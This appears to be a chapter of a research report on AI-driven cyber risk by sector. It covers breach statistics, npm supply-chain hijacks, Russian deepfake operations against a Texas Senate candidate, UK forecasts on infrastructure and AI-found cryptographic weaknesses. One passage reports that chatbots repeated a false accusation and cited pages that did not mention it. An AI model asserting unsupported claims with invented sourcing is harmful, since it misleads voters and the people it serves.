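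The ratings predate Claude Mythos Preview and the Astra models, but they aren't necessarily too low, because the experts were judging a five-year period and some expected rapid progress. One participant extended METR's time-horizon trend and concluded that by 2030 agents could overcome any digital security challenge solvable today.

About 45% of the experts worked at universities and 5% in government, so few are likely to have known about classified attacks on armed forces. Some volunteered through a public form, and people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may worry about it more than most.

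The Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the study and reviewed its design. Saeri and colleagues say the bank did not influence how they collected, analysed or reported the data, but two of the many co-authors work there. A sponsor that reviews a survey's design can affect its questions and categories, though the bank had no obvious reason to want finance rated as highly vulnerable. The data are public, so other researchers can check the analysis.

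### Breach counts by sector

Verizon, a US telecoms company, collects cases from almost a hundred contributors, including investigators, police and insurers. Its 2026 report covers more than 31,000 incidents in 145 countries between late 2024 and late 2025. An incident is any event that compromises the secrecy, accuracy or availability of data or systems. More than 22,000 of the incidents were breaches, meaning that an unauthorised party was confirmed to have obtained data.

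| Industry | Incidents | Breaches | Breaches as a share of incidents | Breaches with an espionage motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | 3,627 | 2,713 | 75% | 15% |
| Professional services | 3,578 | 2,558 | 71% | 5% |
| Public administration | 3,634 | 2,410 | 66% | 33% |
| Health care | 1,492 | 1,438 | 96% | 2% |
| Finance | 3,809 | 1,300 | 34% | 3% |
| Education | 1,302 | 1,252 | 96% | 21% |
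| Information | 1,703 | 1,099 | 65% | 16% |
| Utilities | 638 | 597 | 94% | 71% |

Finance had more incidents than any other industry, but only about a third of them were confirmed breaches. Banks may be better at stopping intruders before they reach data. They may also face more denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website with traffic until it stops working but rarely expose data. Verizon's totals don't show which explanation matters more.

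The contrast with the expert ranking is even greater if we group Verizon's figures by the Delphi study's sectors. Manufacturing, farming, mining and construction together had 3,830 breaches, more than any other group, yet the experts rated this sector among the least vulnerable. Trade, transport and utilities together had 3,103.

The order is different in European data. ENISA (2026), the EU's cybersecurity agency, found that public administration accounted for 31.8% of the incidents it recorded in 2025, followed by business services (8.5%), transport (8%), manufacturing (6.9%) and finance (5.6%). Public administration's share was 38% in the previous edition of ENISA's report, according to CADE's *ENISA reports rising DDoS attacks against EU public administrations*.

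Neither dataset shows how AI has changed each sector's risk, because neither separates attacks that used AI from the rest. Both also cover the period before Mythos Preview, as Computer Weekly points out for Verizon's data. Verizon did find that attackers were using AI for many tasks, mostly to build tools for well-known techniques.

### Why the counts and the ranking differ

The number of breaches in a data set depends on more than how vulnerable a sector is:

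$$B = n \times r \times s$$

B is the number of recorded breaches, n is the number of organisations in the sector, r is the average number of breaches per organisation, and s is the share of breaches that reach the data set.

A large sector can therefore have many breaches even if each organisation in it is fairly safe. Manufacturing had about 2.5 times as many breaches as information. If there were five times as many manufacturers as information companies, the breach rate per company would be about twice as high in information as in manufacturing. Neither report's headline figures adjust for the number of organisations in each sector.

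Reporting rules affect incident counts. Suppose there are 10,000 hospitals and 10,000 manufacturers, and each group has 500 breaches a year. If the law makes hospitals report leaks of patient records but manufacturers have no such duty, 400 of the hospitals' breaches might become known and only 100 of the manufacturers'. Hospitals would then appear four times as vulnerable, even though the risk was the same. Verizon itself warns that reporting rules, outside scrutiny and sample size can distort comparisons between industries.

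Gaps in reporting matter most for national security. Armed forces have strong reasons to keep successful attacks secret. Verizon's industry classification also puts armed forces under public administration and weapons makers under manufacturing. The data therefore can't confirm or refute the experts' rating of national security.

The most frequent attacks also aren't always the most harmful. Denial-of-service attacks made up 51.3% of the activity ENISA recorded, and political activists carried out many of them against public bodies. Financially motivated attacks made up 29.3% of incidents, but ENISA judged them, and ransomware in particular, the most damaging in the short term. For example, 100 attacks that each take a ministry's website offline at a cost of $10,000 would cost $1 million in total, while a single ransomware attack that stops a factory could cost $20 million.

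The experts' ratings also reflect how badly a sector would suffer, so they can account for disasters that have never happened and are missing from counts of past breaches. In finance, for example, the IMF mainly worries that AI could spread an attack quickly through technology that many institutions share.

Incident counts also tend to hide the role of suppliers. Suppose an intruder at Tarnfield, the invented hosting company, steals data belonging to 40 of its customers. If investigators record every victim, the data set gains one breach in information and 40 in other industries. In Verizon's data, 48% of breaches involved a third party such as a software or service supplier, up from about 30% in the previous edition. Some of these suppliers are outside the information sector, but many breaches in other sectors probably began at an information company.

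Influence operations hardly appear in breach counts, because spreading false stories doesn't require stealing data. The information sector's low position in those counts therefore doesn't reflect disinformation, one of the main reasons the experts rated it so highly.

### Five sectors compared by their security chiefs

Larry Clinton, president of the Internet Security Alliance, a US industry group, describes a third comparison, in which security chiefs from defence, energy, health care, finance and information technology reported the problems AI was causing them. AI tools then compared the five reports and found eight nearly identical points.

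In every sector, organisations were adopting AI faster than they could set rules for it, and attackers were moving faster than human reviewers could respond. The main threats were large-scale fraud, impersonation, tampering with training data and break-ins through suppliers. People in all five sectors also said that smaller organisations, such as community banks, rural hospitals and small defence suppliers, could not cope alone.

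Clinton concludes that the sectors "diverge on consequence rather than diagnosis". A failure in energy can endanger people and cut off supplies, one in health care can harm patients, one in defence can expose secrets, and one in finance can damage confidence in the whole system. Information technology differs because the other four depend on it.

If that is right, it is more useful to ask what would happen if a sector's defences failed than to ask which sector has the weakest defences. Responding to an attack can also be disruptive. For example, in sectors that run physical equipment, isolating a compromised machine often interrupts the service.

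This is weaker evidence than the Delphi study. The Internet Security Alliance's *AI and Cybersecurity in Financial Services* (2026) draws mainly on a presentation by one Mastercard executive. The defence paper, *A CISO's Risk Picture* (2026), draws on a presentation by the security chief of the contractor Leidos, who also chairs the alliance's board. All five sectors preferred incentives to detailed legal requirements, which suits the companies involved. Searching for common themes may also make the sectors look more alike than they are.

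Verizon's data do support the point about smaller organisations. Small and medium-sized businesses had 7,152 breaches, about a third of the total. A small bank may therefore have more in common with a small clinic than with a large bank. An average for the whole finance sector would not show this.

### Where the evidence agrees

The expert ranking and the incident counts agree best on finance. It had the most incidents in Verizon's data, and 98% of its breaches had a financial motive, which fits the experts' concern about fraud. Breach counts probably understate fraud, because a scam that tricks a customer into sending money to a criminal may never be counted as a breach at the bank.

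The incident data support national security's ranking only indirectly, because they concern civilian bodies rather than armed forces. A third of the breaches in public administration had an espionage motive, and ENISA found that Russian state-linked groups mainly targeted central government and diplomatic bodies.

The argument that the information sector is especially exposed rests on its roles as a supplier to other sectors and a channel for news. The growing share of breaches that involve third parties supports the argument about the first role, but breach data can't be used to test the second.

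### Sectors the ranking may understate

Public administration is probably more exposed to hacking than its absence from the experts' top three suggests. It ranks first in ENISA's incident count and third in Verizon's. Many of the incidents ENISA counted were brief website outages, but Verizon's figure includes only confirmed breaches. ENISA's *Public administration increasingly targeted by DDoS attacks* places the sector in a "risk zone", partly because it is still adapting to new EU security rules.

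Manufacturing may be the largest omission. Intruders got in by exploiting a software flaw in 38% of manufacturing breaches, compared with 22% in finance. If those shares apply to all recorded breaches, intruders got in this way about 1,030 times in manufacturing and 290 times in finance. AI is making these attacks faster and cheaper, so sectors where they already work well may suffer most. Organisations in Verizon's data took a median of 43 days to fully fix flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting, up from 32 days a year earlier.

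The quality of a sector's defences also matters. *NIS360* (Skritaite, Philippou and Komzaite-Kraujale, 2026) compares European sectors by how mature their security is and how critical they are. Banking, electricity and telecommunications have the most mature security, while health care, public administration and water face greater difficulties, according to CADE's *ENISA report highlights uneven cybersecurity maturity across critical sectors under NIS2*. Banking and telecommunications nevertheless belong to sectors that the experts rated as most vulnerable. Even a well-defended bank can still suffer badly if an attack succeeds. But weaker defences could make hospitals and water companies easier targets for attackers who use AI to search thousands of networks for neglected systems.

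The experts rated health care as highly vulnerable to several risks, but the risks the study highlights are mostly problems with the AI that hospitals use. A ransomware attack can delay treatment even at a hospital that uses no AI. Health care also had more confirmed breaches than finance, despite fewer than half as many incidents.

Energy and water are the hardest to judge. Utilities had only 597 breaches, but 71% of them had an espionage motive, the highest share of any industry in Verizon's data. Some intruders may have been gathering information for a later attack, which a count of stolen data would not show. The Delphi ratings don't resolve this either, because experts had to give one score to a sector that includes both water companies and clothes shops. An expert who would have given water companies a 5 and shops a 2 might have given the sector a 3.

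## Information: shared software, networks and public debate

The information sector is exposed because other sectors depend on its software, servers and networks, and because the public gets news through its websites, broadcasts and platforms. In May 2026, attackers published 639 malicious versions of shared software components within an hour. In October, a fake video that researchers traced to a Russian group made a false accusation against a US Senate candidate. The video drew about 857,000 views in a day, but the candidate won the election.

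MIT's experts gave the information sector median ratings of 4 to 5 out of 5 for harms such as disinformation and loss of privacy. These ratings probably understate how much depends on the sector, because the experts scored each sector separately. Damage that a software supplier passes on to a hospital, for example, would count towards health care.

### How one supplier reaches thousands of customers

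Most programs consist largely of components that someone else wrote. Developers download them from public registries such as npm, the main registry for JavaScript, a language that most websites use. Components often rely on other components, so a program can contain hundreds that its developer never chose. Suppose the customer website of Tarnfield, the invented hosting company, contains 500 components, and attackers have a 1 in 10,000 chance of hijacking any one of them in a given year. The chance that they hijack at least one is:

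$$1 - 0.9999^{500} \approx 0.05$$

Tarnfield would face this 5% risk even if its own staff made no mistakes. The malicious code can also arrive without anyone at Tarnfield choosing to install it, because the software that assembles a program often automatically fetches the newest version of each component.

An intruder with an administrator account at Tarnfield, a cloud host, may be able to open many customers' servers and backups without attacking each customer separately. At a telecoms carrier, an intruder could collect records of who calls whom, or read the login codes that banks send by text message. Encryption protects the content of most web traffic even on a compromised network, but it doesn't protect ordinary text messages.

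Failures spread through the same connections. If Tarnfield's servers stop, the services that its bank, ministry and newspaper customers run on them stop too. A customer can rent backup space from a second host, but this won't help if both hosts rely on a carrier that fails or run the same faulty software.

Attackers with AI agents already go after such suppliers, as the ARTEX attack on ConnectWise's customers shows.

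### Hijacked components in 2025 and 2026

On 8 September 2025, attackers slipped malicious code into 18 widely used npm components. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that the malicious versions were available for about two and a half hours. One of the components, chalk, had an estimated 300 million downloads a week. At an even rate, the number of downloads in that time would be:

$$300 \text{ million} \times \frac{2.5}{168} \approx 4.5 \text{ million}$$

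The number of victims was certainly much smaller than the number of downloads. Many of those downloads would have been older, clean versions, and one company's systems may download the same component thousands of times. Still, if 1% of the downloads were the malicious version, 45,000 copies would have been downloaded.

The attacks of 2026 spread by themselves. The malicious software in the Mini Shai-Hulud campaign steals passwords and keys from developers' machines, as VPNCentral's *Over 600 npm package versions hit in Mini Shai-Hulud supply chain attack* explains. Some of these keys let a developer publish new versions of a component, and the software uses them to infect that developer's other components, which then infect more developers.

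On 19 May, hackers published 639 malicious versions of 323 software components, according to TechRadar's *Mini Shai-Hulud hackers publish over 600 compromised npm packages*. A charting component that uses the affected code has more than a million downloads a week, according to *Active npm Supply Chain Attack Compromises 323 Packages* (Witts, 2026).

Two more attacks followed within two months. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported that on 1 June an attacker bypassed code review at the software company Red Hat and compromised at least 32 components that carry its name. In July, attackers broke into the automated system that builds and publishes components for AsyncAPI, an open-source project. Microsoft (2026) found five malicious versions, whose hidden code ran as soon as a program loaded one of them.

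Phoenix Security's *The Acceleration* counts 14 such campaigns in 2025 and 37 in the first half of 2026, more than five times the previous year's rate. Phoenix is a security vendor, and its data are incomplete. The paper lists 497 malicious packages for those six months, fewer than the versions attackers published in one hour in May. Attacks have probably become more frequent, but the exact rate is uncertain.

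It is unclear what part, if any, AI played in these attacks. A program can steal keys and copy itself by following fixed rules, without an AI model. AI could still make such attacks more common by helping with the first step, because an agent that can find a forgotten access key in minutes could also find a developer's publishing key. Copycats are already active, and Unit 42 says they have made it harder to tell who is responsible for an attack.

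### Volunteers and shared code

Many widely used software components depend on a few unpaid maintainers. A maintainer with an ordinary account may be able to publish code that reaches millions of machines within hours, so an attacker needs only to deceive that person or steal their key. A company with that reach would normally have a security team, but a volunteer may work alone.

AI has added to their work by finding flaws for them to deal with, which leaves them less time to check who contributes code. Paid staff don't fully solve the problem either, as the Red Hat case shows.

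Hijacked components also complicate the advice to install updates quickly. A company that waited three days before installing any new version would have avoided the September 2025 attack. But attackers often start exploiting serious flaws within three days, so the same delay could leave the company exposed. A reasonable compromise is to install fixes for known, serious flaws at once and delay routine updates for a few days while security companies scan them. Someone still has to check that an urgent fix is genuine, because an attacker can describe a malicious version as an urgent fix.

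### How foreign governments use AI to influence opinion

*Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation* (Drozdiak, 2026) reports that all three countries use AI in influence operations, citing people familiar with US intelligence and independent researchers. Their operatives have used models such as ChatGPT and Claude to plan large campaigns as well as to write posts. Two of the sources called Russia the most aggressive in the months before the November 2026 US elections, and said China and Iran were also active. In mid-October it was not clear whether any of the three countries was using AI to plan operations against those elections. The sources were anonymous, and the public evidence on China is especially thin.

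In October, OpenAI said it had stopped an Iranian attempt to place almost 100 invented news stories, under the names of seven imaginary reporters, in small and medium-sized news outlets around the world. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes how the operatives used ChatGPT to invent the reporters and write their articles. News outlets published some of the articles.

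A hundred articles is very little content by social media standards, but readers already trusted the outlets that the operatives used. Russia used the same method in 2016 with an invented author and in 2020 with real freelance journalists who did not know whom they were working for. AI makes it easier to keep up several false identities at once, but an editor still has to accept the articles.

Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote for* (2026) reports that US intelligence blamed Russia for a series of videos in which faked celebrities urged Americans not to vote for Democrats. Mark Warner and Jim Himes, Democrats on the congressional intelligence committees, disclosed Russia's online campaign against congressional candidates. Their party was the target, so they had an interest in publicising it, but independent researchers found similar Russian activity.

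### The Talarico video

The best-documented case is an operation against James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas. On 20 October, the day after early voting began there, a new account with few followers posted two videos on X that falsely accused him of misconduct. NPR's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026) describes how the accusation spread:

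1. A network of 15 accounts, which a researcher identified as automated, shared the post immediately.
2. About 12 hours later, three accounts with large followings posted one of the videos themselves. Researchers had seen all three promote the same group's claims before.
3. Other accounts put those posts in their replies to politicians and journalists.
4. By late the next day, X had suspended the first account and one of the large ones. The other two had deleted their posts.

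Several research groups attributed the videos to Storm-1516, a Russian operation that in 2024 spread a similar false accusation against Tim Walz, then the Democratic candidate for vice-president. The research company Graphika said AI had probably generated the videos. Darren Linvill, who studies propaganda at Clemson University, says Storm-1516 typically films real actors and uses AI to change their faces.

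Fifteen automated accounts gave the post its first push, but it probably owed most of its reach to the large accounts, which had spent years building an audience. The view count can also exceed the number of people who watched, since one person can watch a video several times and automated accounts can add views.

Almost 24 hours after the video appeared, the monitoring company NewsGuard asked several AI chatbots whether anyone had accused Talarico of abuse. Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the false claim, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. Google's AI Overview, the summary that appears above search results, also repeated it, citing pages that did not mention the accusation.

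Such errors are most likely in what researchers call a data void, a period when a new claim is online but no reliable source has examined it. A chatbot that searches the web then may find little except the claim. Search engines have long had the same problem, but they show a list of sources that the reader can judge, while a chatbot gives a single answer. It isn't clear whether Storm-1516 was trying to reach the chatbots or just benefited from their mistakes.

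### The November 2026 elections

Most of the AI content that voters saw was probably open campaigning. *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (Wesleyan Media Project, 2026) found at least 164 political ads that had used AI by early September. *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) put spending on such ads at $187 million by the end of the campaign. That was more than 3,000 times the total for the 2024 elections, partly because the 2024 total was so small, at most about $62,000.

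Groups on the Republican side produced 90% of the AI-generated political ads, yet the Democrats won both chambers of Congress and outperformed the polls. Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, also notes that Talarico won despite being one of the main targets of deepfakes. These results make a large effect unlikely but can't rule out a small one, because the Republicans might have lost by more without the ads. To measure the effect, researchers would have to compare similar voters who did and did not see the ads.

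Some people also got ordinary election information from AI. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) reports that only 8% of US adults said they had asked a chatbot about the election. Researchers at Princeton found that chatbots and AI search summaries answered about 92–95% of practical voting questions correctly, but did worse in Spanish than in English or Chinese. If each of those 8% had asked one such question, about one adult in 200 would have received a wrong answer. More people may have seen errors in search summaries, which appear even when people haven't chosen to use a chatbot.

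Himes said there was no sign that any foreign country could interfere with the voting itself, or intended to. False claims of fraud were common, but many started from real problems such as power cuts and faulty machines, and needed no AI. Open Measures' *After the Vote* found that these rumours faded quickly after President Trump said he was willing to accept the results. When he later shared posts that questioned the voting machines, they excited some activists but did not spread widely or lead to disruption. Leaders' statements and their supporters' readiness to act on them seem to have mattered more than the number of posts.

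### Does cheap false content change beliefs?

Sceptics argue that propagandists have always had enough content. People already have far more to read than they have time for. Someone who reads 200 posts a day will still read 200 if the supply of false ones grows tenfold, and which posts they see depends on the accounts they follow and how the platform ranks them. Demand also limits the effect of propaganda, because people tend to accept what fits their existing views. "It is hard to persuade anybody of anything, ever," Linvill told NPR, though he thinks propaganda can reinforce beliefs.

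Campaigns had to pay for people to see their ads, even though AI can make a video for very little money. The 164 ads that the Wesleyan Media Project counted cost nearly $490,000 each on average. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* speculates that such ads mainly reach influencers who already support the candidate, which may help more with fundraising than with winning votes.

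Findings from earlier elections are similar. The Alan Turing Institute found almost no evidence that AI had affected the European elections it studied in 2024, according to VICE. The R Street Institute, a US think tank, says AI did far less harm that year than people had feared.

A single video is unlikely to have a large effect. If 500,000 people watched the Talarico video, 10% of them were Texans who planned to vote, and it changed the minds of 2% of those Texans, it would have changed 1,000 votes. That would matter only in an extremely close race.

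Those who disagree worry most about malicious swarms. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025) describes groups of thousands of AI-run accounts that can act as separate people, respond to what others write and adjust their approach. Older networks of automated accounts mostly repeat the same message, which makes them easier to spot. A swarm could make a fringe opinion look common, and people are often influenced by what others seem to believe. It could do this without winning an argument, so evidence that arguments rarely change minds doesn't fully answer this concern.

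The effect depends on the size of the audience. If n real people comment on a topic, a share s of them hold some view, and an operator adds f fake accounts that all hold it, the share that readers see is:

$$\frac{sn + f}{n + f}$$

Suppose 100 residents discuss a plan to close a local hospital, and 30% support it. An operator who adds 100 fake supporters raises apparent support to 65%. In a national debate with 10,000 real comments, the same 100 accounts would raise it only from 30% to 30.7%. Swarms are therefore likely to be most effective in small groups, which few researchers monitor.

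A swarm could also target individuals, for example by sending a journalist or a local politician thousands of abusive messages that seem to come from different people and change with each reply. Such a campaign can succeed without changing anyone's opinion if the target stops writing or leaves office.

*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) extends the argument to Africa, using Mali and Ethiopia as examples. Both have armed conflict, deeply divided online debate and restricted media, so false claims may meet less resistance there than in the United States. Models have less training data in African languages, which could make propaganda in them clumsier but also weaken the tools that detect it.

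So far, the evidence on the volume of content favours the sceptics. A huge increase in AI advertising had no visible effect, and in the Talarico case a few large accounts probably mattered more than the automated ones. The warning about swarms is a reasoned forecast with little direct evidence. But a successful swarm would look like ordinary public opinion, so researchers would be more likely to notice the swarms that fail.

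The sceptics' case is also weaker for chatbots, because someone who asks one about a candidate is already paying attention and wants an answer, while a false post has to compete for attention. Nobody has published how many people received the false answer about Talarico, so the size of this effect is unknown.

False content can also do harm without persuading anyone. Lisa Kaplan, whose company Alethea tracks such operations, thinks that late in a campaign they mostly aim to change who votes by provoking anger or fear. Nathaniel Persily, an expert on election law, worries most that dishonest people can dismiss real recordings as fakes, according to Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026). Chatbots are little help in settling such disputes. Ahmed writes that in tests by the Brennan Center, a US policy institute, most could not recognise AI-generated images, audio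 or video, even those they had made themselves.

### What protects the sector

Account checks are the most direct defence against hijacked components. A registry can ask for a second confirmation before it publishes a new version, and can issue publishing keys that expire within minutes, so a stolen key soon stops working. These measures would not stop every attack, since Unit 42 found that one of the May campaigns got in without stolen login details.

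AI agents need similar limits. An agent that writes software may install components and hold its own keys, so a malicious component could take over everything the agent can access. Clinton reports that security chiefs see most of the risk in an agent's permissions and connections, not in the model itself. Companies already manage staff permissions and can extend the same controls to agents.

Early access to strong models helps suppliers find flaws in their code before attackers do. It helps less when an attacker uses a stolen account, because the attacker adds malicious code rather than exploiting an existing flaw. But a supplier could have a model check each new version of a component before installing it.

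Skilled staff matter most once an attack has begun. After the May attack, developers had to return to versions released before 18 May and replace any passwords and keys that the malware might have copied. A company can do this within hours only if it knows which of its programs contain the affected components. Small firms often have no list of the components their programs use and nobody assigned to keep one.

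Responding quickly also matters against manipulation. X had flagged that the account behind the Talarico videos might be hiding its location, but did not suspend it until the next day. A platform could limit how far a new account's posts spread until it has checked them, though this would also delay real news from honest newcomers. AI companies could have their chatbots warn users when a claim is new and has few sources. Google and Microsoft had announced election safeguards in September, a month before their products repeated the false accusation.

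One expert in MIT's study argued that "the platforms should bear the brunt of our concern", because they are the best place to intervene. They have also had less help from the US government. The Brennan Center's *Trump Administration Cuts Make Elections More Vulnerable to Foreign Influence and Disinformation* (2026) reports that the government has cut staff and closed centres that tracked foreign influence. Federal cooperation with states and companies had also weakened before the elections, according to *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Because fewer people are looking for covert campaigns, the public record for 2026 may miss more of them than the records for earlier years did.

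## National security: espionage, infrastructure and cryptography

In November 2026, Britain's NCSC judged it "highly likely" that attackers would use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on the country's critical infrastructure by 2028. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that, while testing unreleased models, they had each found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not say which algorithms were weak.

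National security depends on secrets, military systems and essential services such as power and water. MIT's experts rated only the armed forces under this heading, but the states that spy on armed forces also attack ministries, defence contractors and power companies.

### Opponents with time and money

Hostile states were behind three-quarters of the attacks on British critical infrastructure in the year to June 2026, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months* names Russia, China and Iran among those states. Two hundred attacks in five months is more than one a day, but the figure doesn't show how many succeeded.

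States usually want a particular organization's files, such as a ministry's, whereas criminals who can't get into one bank can try another. States can spend years on a target, buy zero-days or recruit an employee, so they could already reach many of their targets without AI. AI mainly lets them work faster and attack more targets.

An intelligence service with 100 specialists, each working 1,600 hours a year, can carry out 200 intrusions a year if each intrusion takes 800 hours. If AI does 80% of the work, the same specialists can carry out 1,000. The service was probably already attacking the most valuable targets. Many of the 800 extra intrusions would therefore hit organisations that were not worth an expert's time before, such as small suppliers and local councils.

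Spies also need to stay unnoticed, sometimes for years, but AI agents still tend to attract attention. A state that has spent a year getting into a ministry may not want to risk losing that access by using one. It could still use AI to find flaws before breaking in and to sort the stolen files afterwards.

### What the official forecasts say

The NCSC uses a fixed probability scale in its formal assessments. "Likely" means 55–75%, "highly likely" means 80–90%, and "almost certain" means at least 95%.

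| Date | Forecast | Wording | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | AI will increase the volume and impact of attacks within two years | "Almost certainly" | Attackers used AI, but nobody has measured the effect on volume |
| May 2025 | By 2027, AI will make parts of intrusions more effective and efficient | "Almost certainly" | Fits the attacks reported since September |
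| June 2026 | By 2028, attackers will use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale | "Likely" | Still open, with early signs |
| November 2026 | By 2028, attackers will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on infrastructure | "Highly likely" | Still open |

The January 2024 forecast ran until January 2026, but the NCSC first reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks from September 2026, eight months later. AI may have increased the number of attacks earlier without anyone noticing. No agency counts AI-assisted attacks, so it is hard to see what could have proved the forecast wrong.

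The May 2025 forecast was more specific and has been more accurate. The NCSC expected AI to help attackers exploit known flaws, and it later found that none of the weaknesses exploited in the autumn attacks were new.

On 22 June 2026, the heads of six Five Eyes cyber security agencies published a joint warning, *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026). They expected frontier models to transform both attack and defence, and wrote, "The timeline is not years, it is months." They gave no probabilities, figures or sources. They didn't define the transformation, so readers can't tell exactly when it has happened. Models did improve greatly within months, as GPT-6 Astra showed by solving AISI's Zero Energy network that autumn. The rise in attacks was slower to appear, as Martin noted in September.

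The NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, which looks ahead to 2028, combines classified intelligence with industry knowledge, academic work and public sources. Outsiders can't check the classified intelligence, but it may cover intrusions that victims never disclosed, which matters more in national security than in most sectors.

To support its November warning, the NCSC cited the surge in flaws that software makers were fixing. This is good evidence that AI makes flaws easier to find, but weaker evidence about malware in power stations. Martin reports that the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said the risk had grown "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us" but because long-tolerated flaws were now easy to find and exploit on a large scale.

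The forecast is also easier to fulfil than it sounds, because a single attack would be enough. Suppose British infrastructure suffers 50 ransomware attacks a year, and each has a 2% chance of involving AI-powered malware. The chance of at least one such attack in two years is:

$$1 - 0.98^{100} \approx 0.87$$

The "highly likely" forecast could therefore come true even if AI played no part in 98% of these attacks, and the attack that fulfilled it might not interrupt any service. The NCSC left the probability out of the headline of its press release, *Cyber chief*, and wrote that the UK was "facing" such attacks within two years.

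In December, the NCSC told organisations to reassess their risk, citing AISI's Zero Energy results. According to KBY Technologies, the agency considers any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier likely to be out of date. The agency also said it was "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could break into a proportion of British company networks, especially those that don't meet basic security standards. That wording is looser than the agency's formal scale, and "a proportion" could mean 2% or 60%. The agency also said that the results were not "proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation today", and that such attacks would probably be detectable.

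### Power, water and other infrastructure

A water company may use the same control system for decades, long after the manufacturer has stopped issuing patches. The Five Eyes cyber security agencies call unsupported systems "easy targets" and single out operational systems with long update cycles as a risk. Even when a patch is available, the company may have to stop its pumps to install it and test them before restarting, so it often waits for a planned shutdown.

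Suppose the maker of a program releases a patch six months before the water company's next shutdown, and an office installs the same patch after 30 days. The time each stays exposed depends on how soon attackers have a working exploit:

| Exploit ready after | Office exposed for | Water company exposed for |
|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 0 days | 122 days |
| 3 days | 27 days | 179 days |

Faster exploits create a new problem for the office, but the water company was already exposed for four months. A rise in the number of attackers may change more for the water company. Old industrial equipment was partly protected because few people knew how to attack it, but AI could make that knowledge much easier to get.

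The NCSC advises organisations to replace or disconnect any internet-facing system that they can't scan, patch or monitor. Until then, they should assume that someone may already have broken into it. Disconnecting a system protects it even if no patch exists. But a company with dozens of remote pumping stations might then have to send staff to each one, and avoiding those trips is part of the reason it connected them. Horne blames decades of "doing tech on the cheap", including running systems past the end of their life.

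Claude Mythos Preview's success on Cooling Tower, AISI's industrial range, shows that a model can work its way through an undefended network to the computers that control simulated equipment. Causing a blackout or contaminating a water supply is harder:

- Staff may notice the intrusion, disconnect the control system and run the equipment by hand.
- Many plants have separate safety devices that stop a machine before it reaches a dangerous state, whatever the control system tells it to do.
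- An attacker has to understand the particular plant. Opening one valve might do nothing, or might trigger an alarm.
- AISI could restart its range after each failure, but a failed attack on a real plant warns the defenders.

In other ways, a real plant may be easier to attack. Its software may be older than the range's, and an equipment maker may have an unmonitored remote connection for maintenance. An attacker can also stop a service without reaching the control system, for example by locking the computers that schedule deliveries. Cooling Tower is therefore better evidence that more groups could soon reach control systems than that they could cause physical damage.

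Britain is spending £70 million on a centre that will use AI to look for flaws across the country's infrastructure. Another £60 million will pay for the first phase of Cyber Shield, a national network of AI agents that detect and block attacks. Finding more flaws helps a water company only if it can fix or isolate them before its next shutdown, so Cyber Shield may help such companies sooner.

### Weaknesses in today's cryptography

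Public-key cryptography lets two computers agree on a secret key over an open network. It also produces digital signatures, which let a device check that an update came from its maker. Its security depends on calculations that are easy to do but very hard to reverse. In RSA, a common method, a computer can quickly multiply two large prime numbers but can't practically recover them from the product.

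Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said that the weaknesses they found lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. Organisations have to change the method itself, because correcting an error in one program won't fix the weaknesses. The companies told the US government and said the public faced no immediate threat. They withheld the names of the algorithms, their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

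They also didn't say how much easier the weaknesses make an attack, which is the most important number. Suppose the best known attack on an algorithm takes 2¹²⁸ steps, and an attacker's computers can perform a billion billion steps a second. Cryptographers would call a discovery that cuts the work to 2¹⁰⁰ steps a weakness because it makes the attack 268 million times faster, even though the attack would still take about 40,000 years. They would use the same word for a discovery that cuts the work to 2⁸⁰ steps, which would let the attacker finish in two weeks.

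Official statements give only a rough idea of the severity. In the *Joint Statement from ONCD, NSA, and CISA on Recent Advances*, the three US agencies wrote that the advances don't pose "an immediate and widespread threat". (ONCD is the White House cyber office, and the NSA gathers electronic intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive networks.) Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, reports that Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, said the discovery was new and valid but would remain "the domain of national security". Whitehouse did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it, which suggests the attack needs a state's resources.

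Outsiders don't agree on which algorithms to worry about. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare, said he had been briefed, and he told people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves, another common method, was affected, according to Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*. But Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that the NSA still accepts RSA with large, 3,072-bit keys as a stopgap for systems that can't yet be upgraded. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, reports that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

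The evidence that the weaknesses exist is fairly strong, even though nobody has published them. Two rival companies reported them, and both took the expensive step of moving the replacement of their own cryptography up to the first half of 2027, from several years away. The NCSC's confirmation is weaker evidence than it seems, because the agency learned of the discovery from the United States. The public does not know how serious the weaknesses are.

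### Why stored secrets are at risk

An opponent can copy encrypted messages today and keep them until it can read them. US agencies warned of this in the NSA's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2023), and the NSA now says that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information for this purpose. A rule of thumb from the cryptographer Michele Mosca shows when secrets are in danger:

$$x + y > z$$

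Here x is how long the information must stay secret, y is how long the owner needs to switch to safer cryptography, and z is how long until someone can break the old cryptography, all in years.

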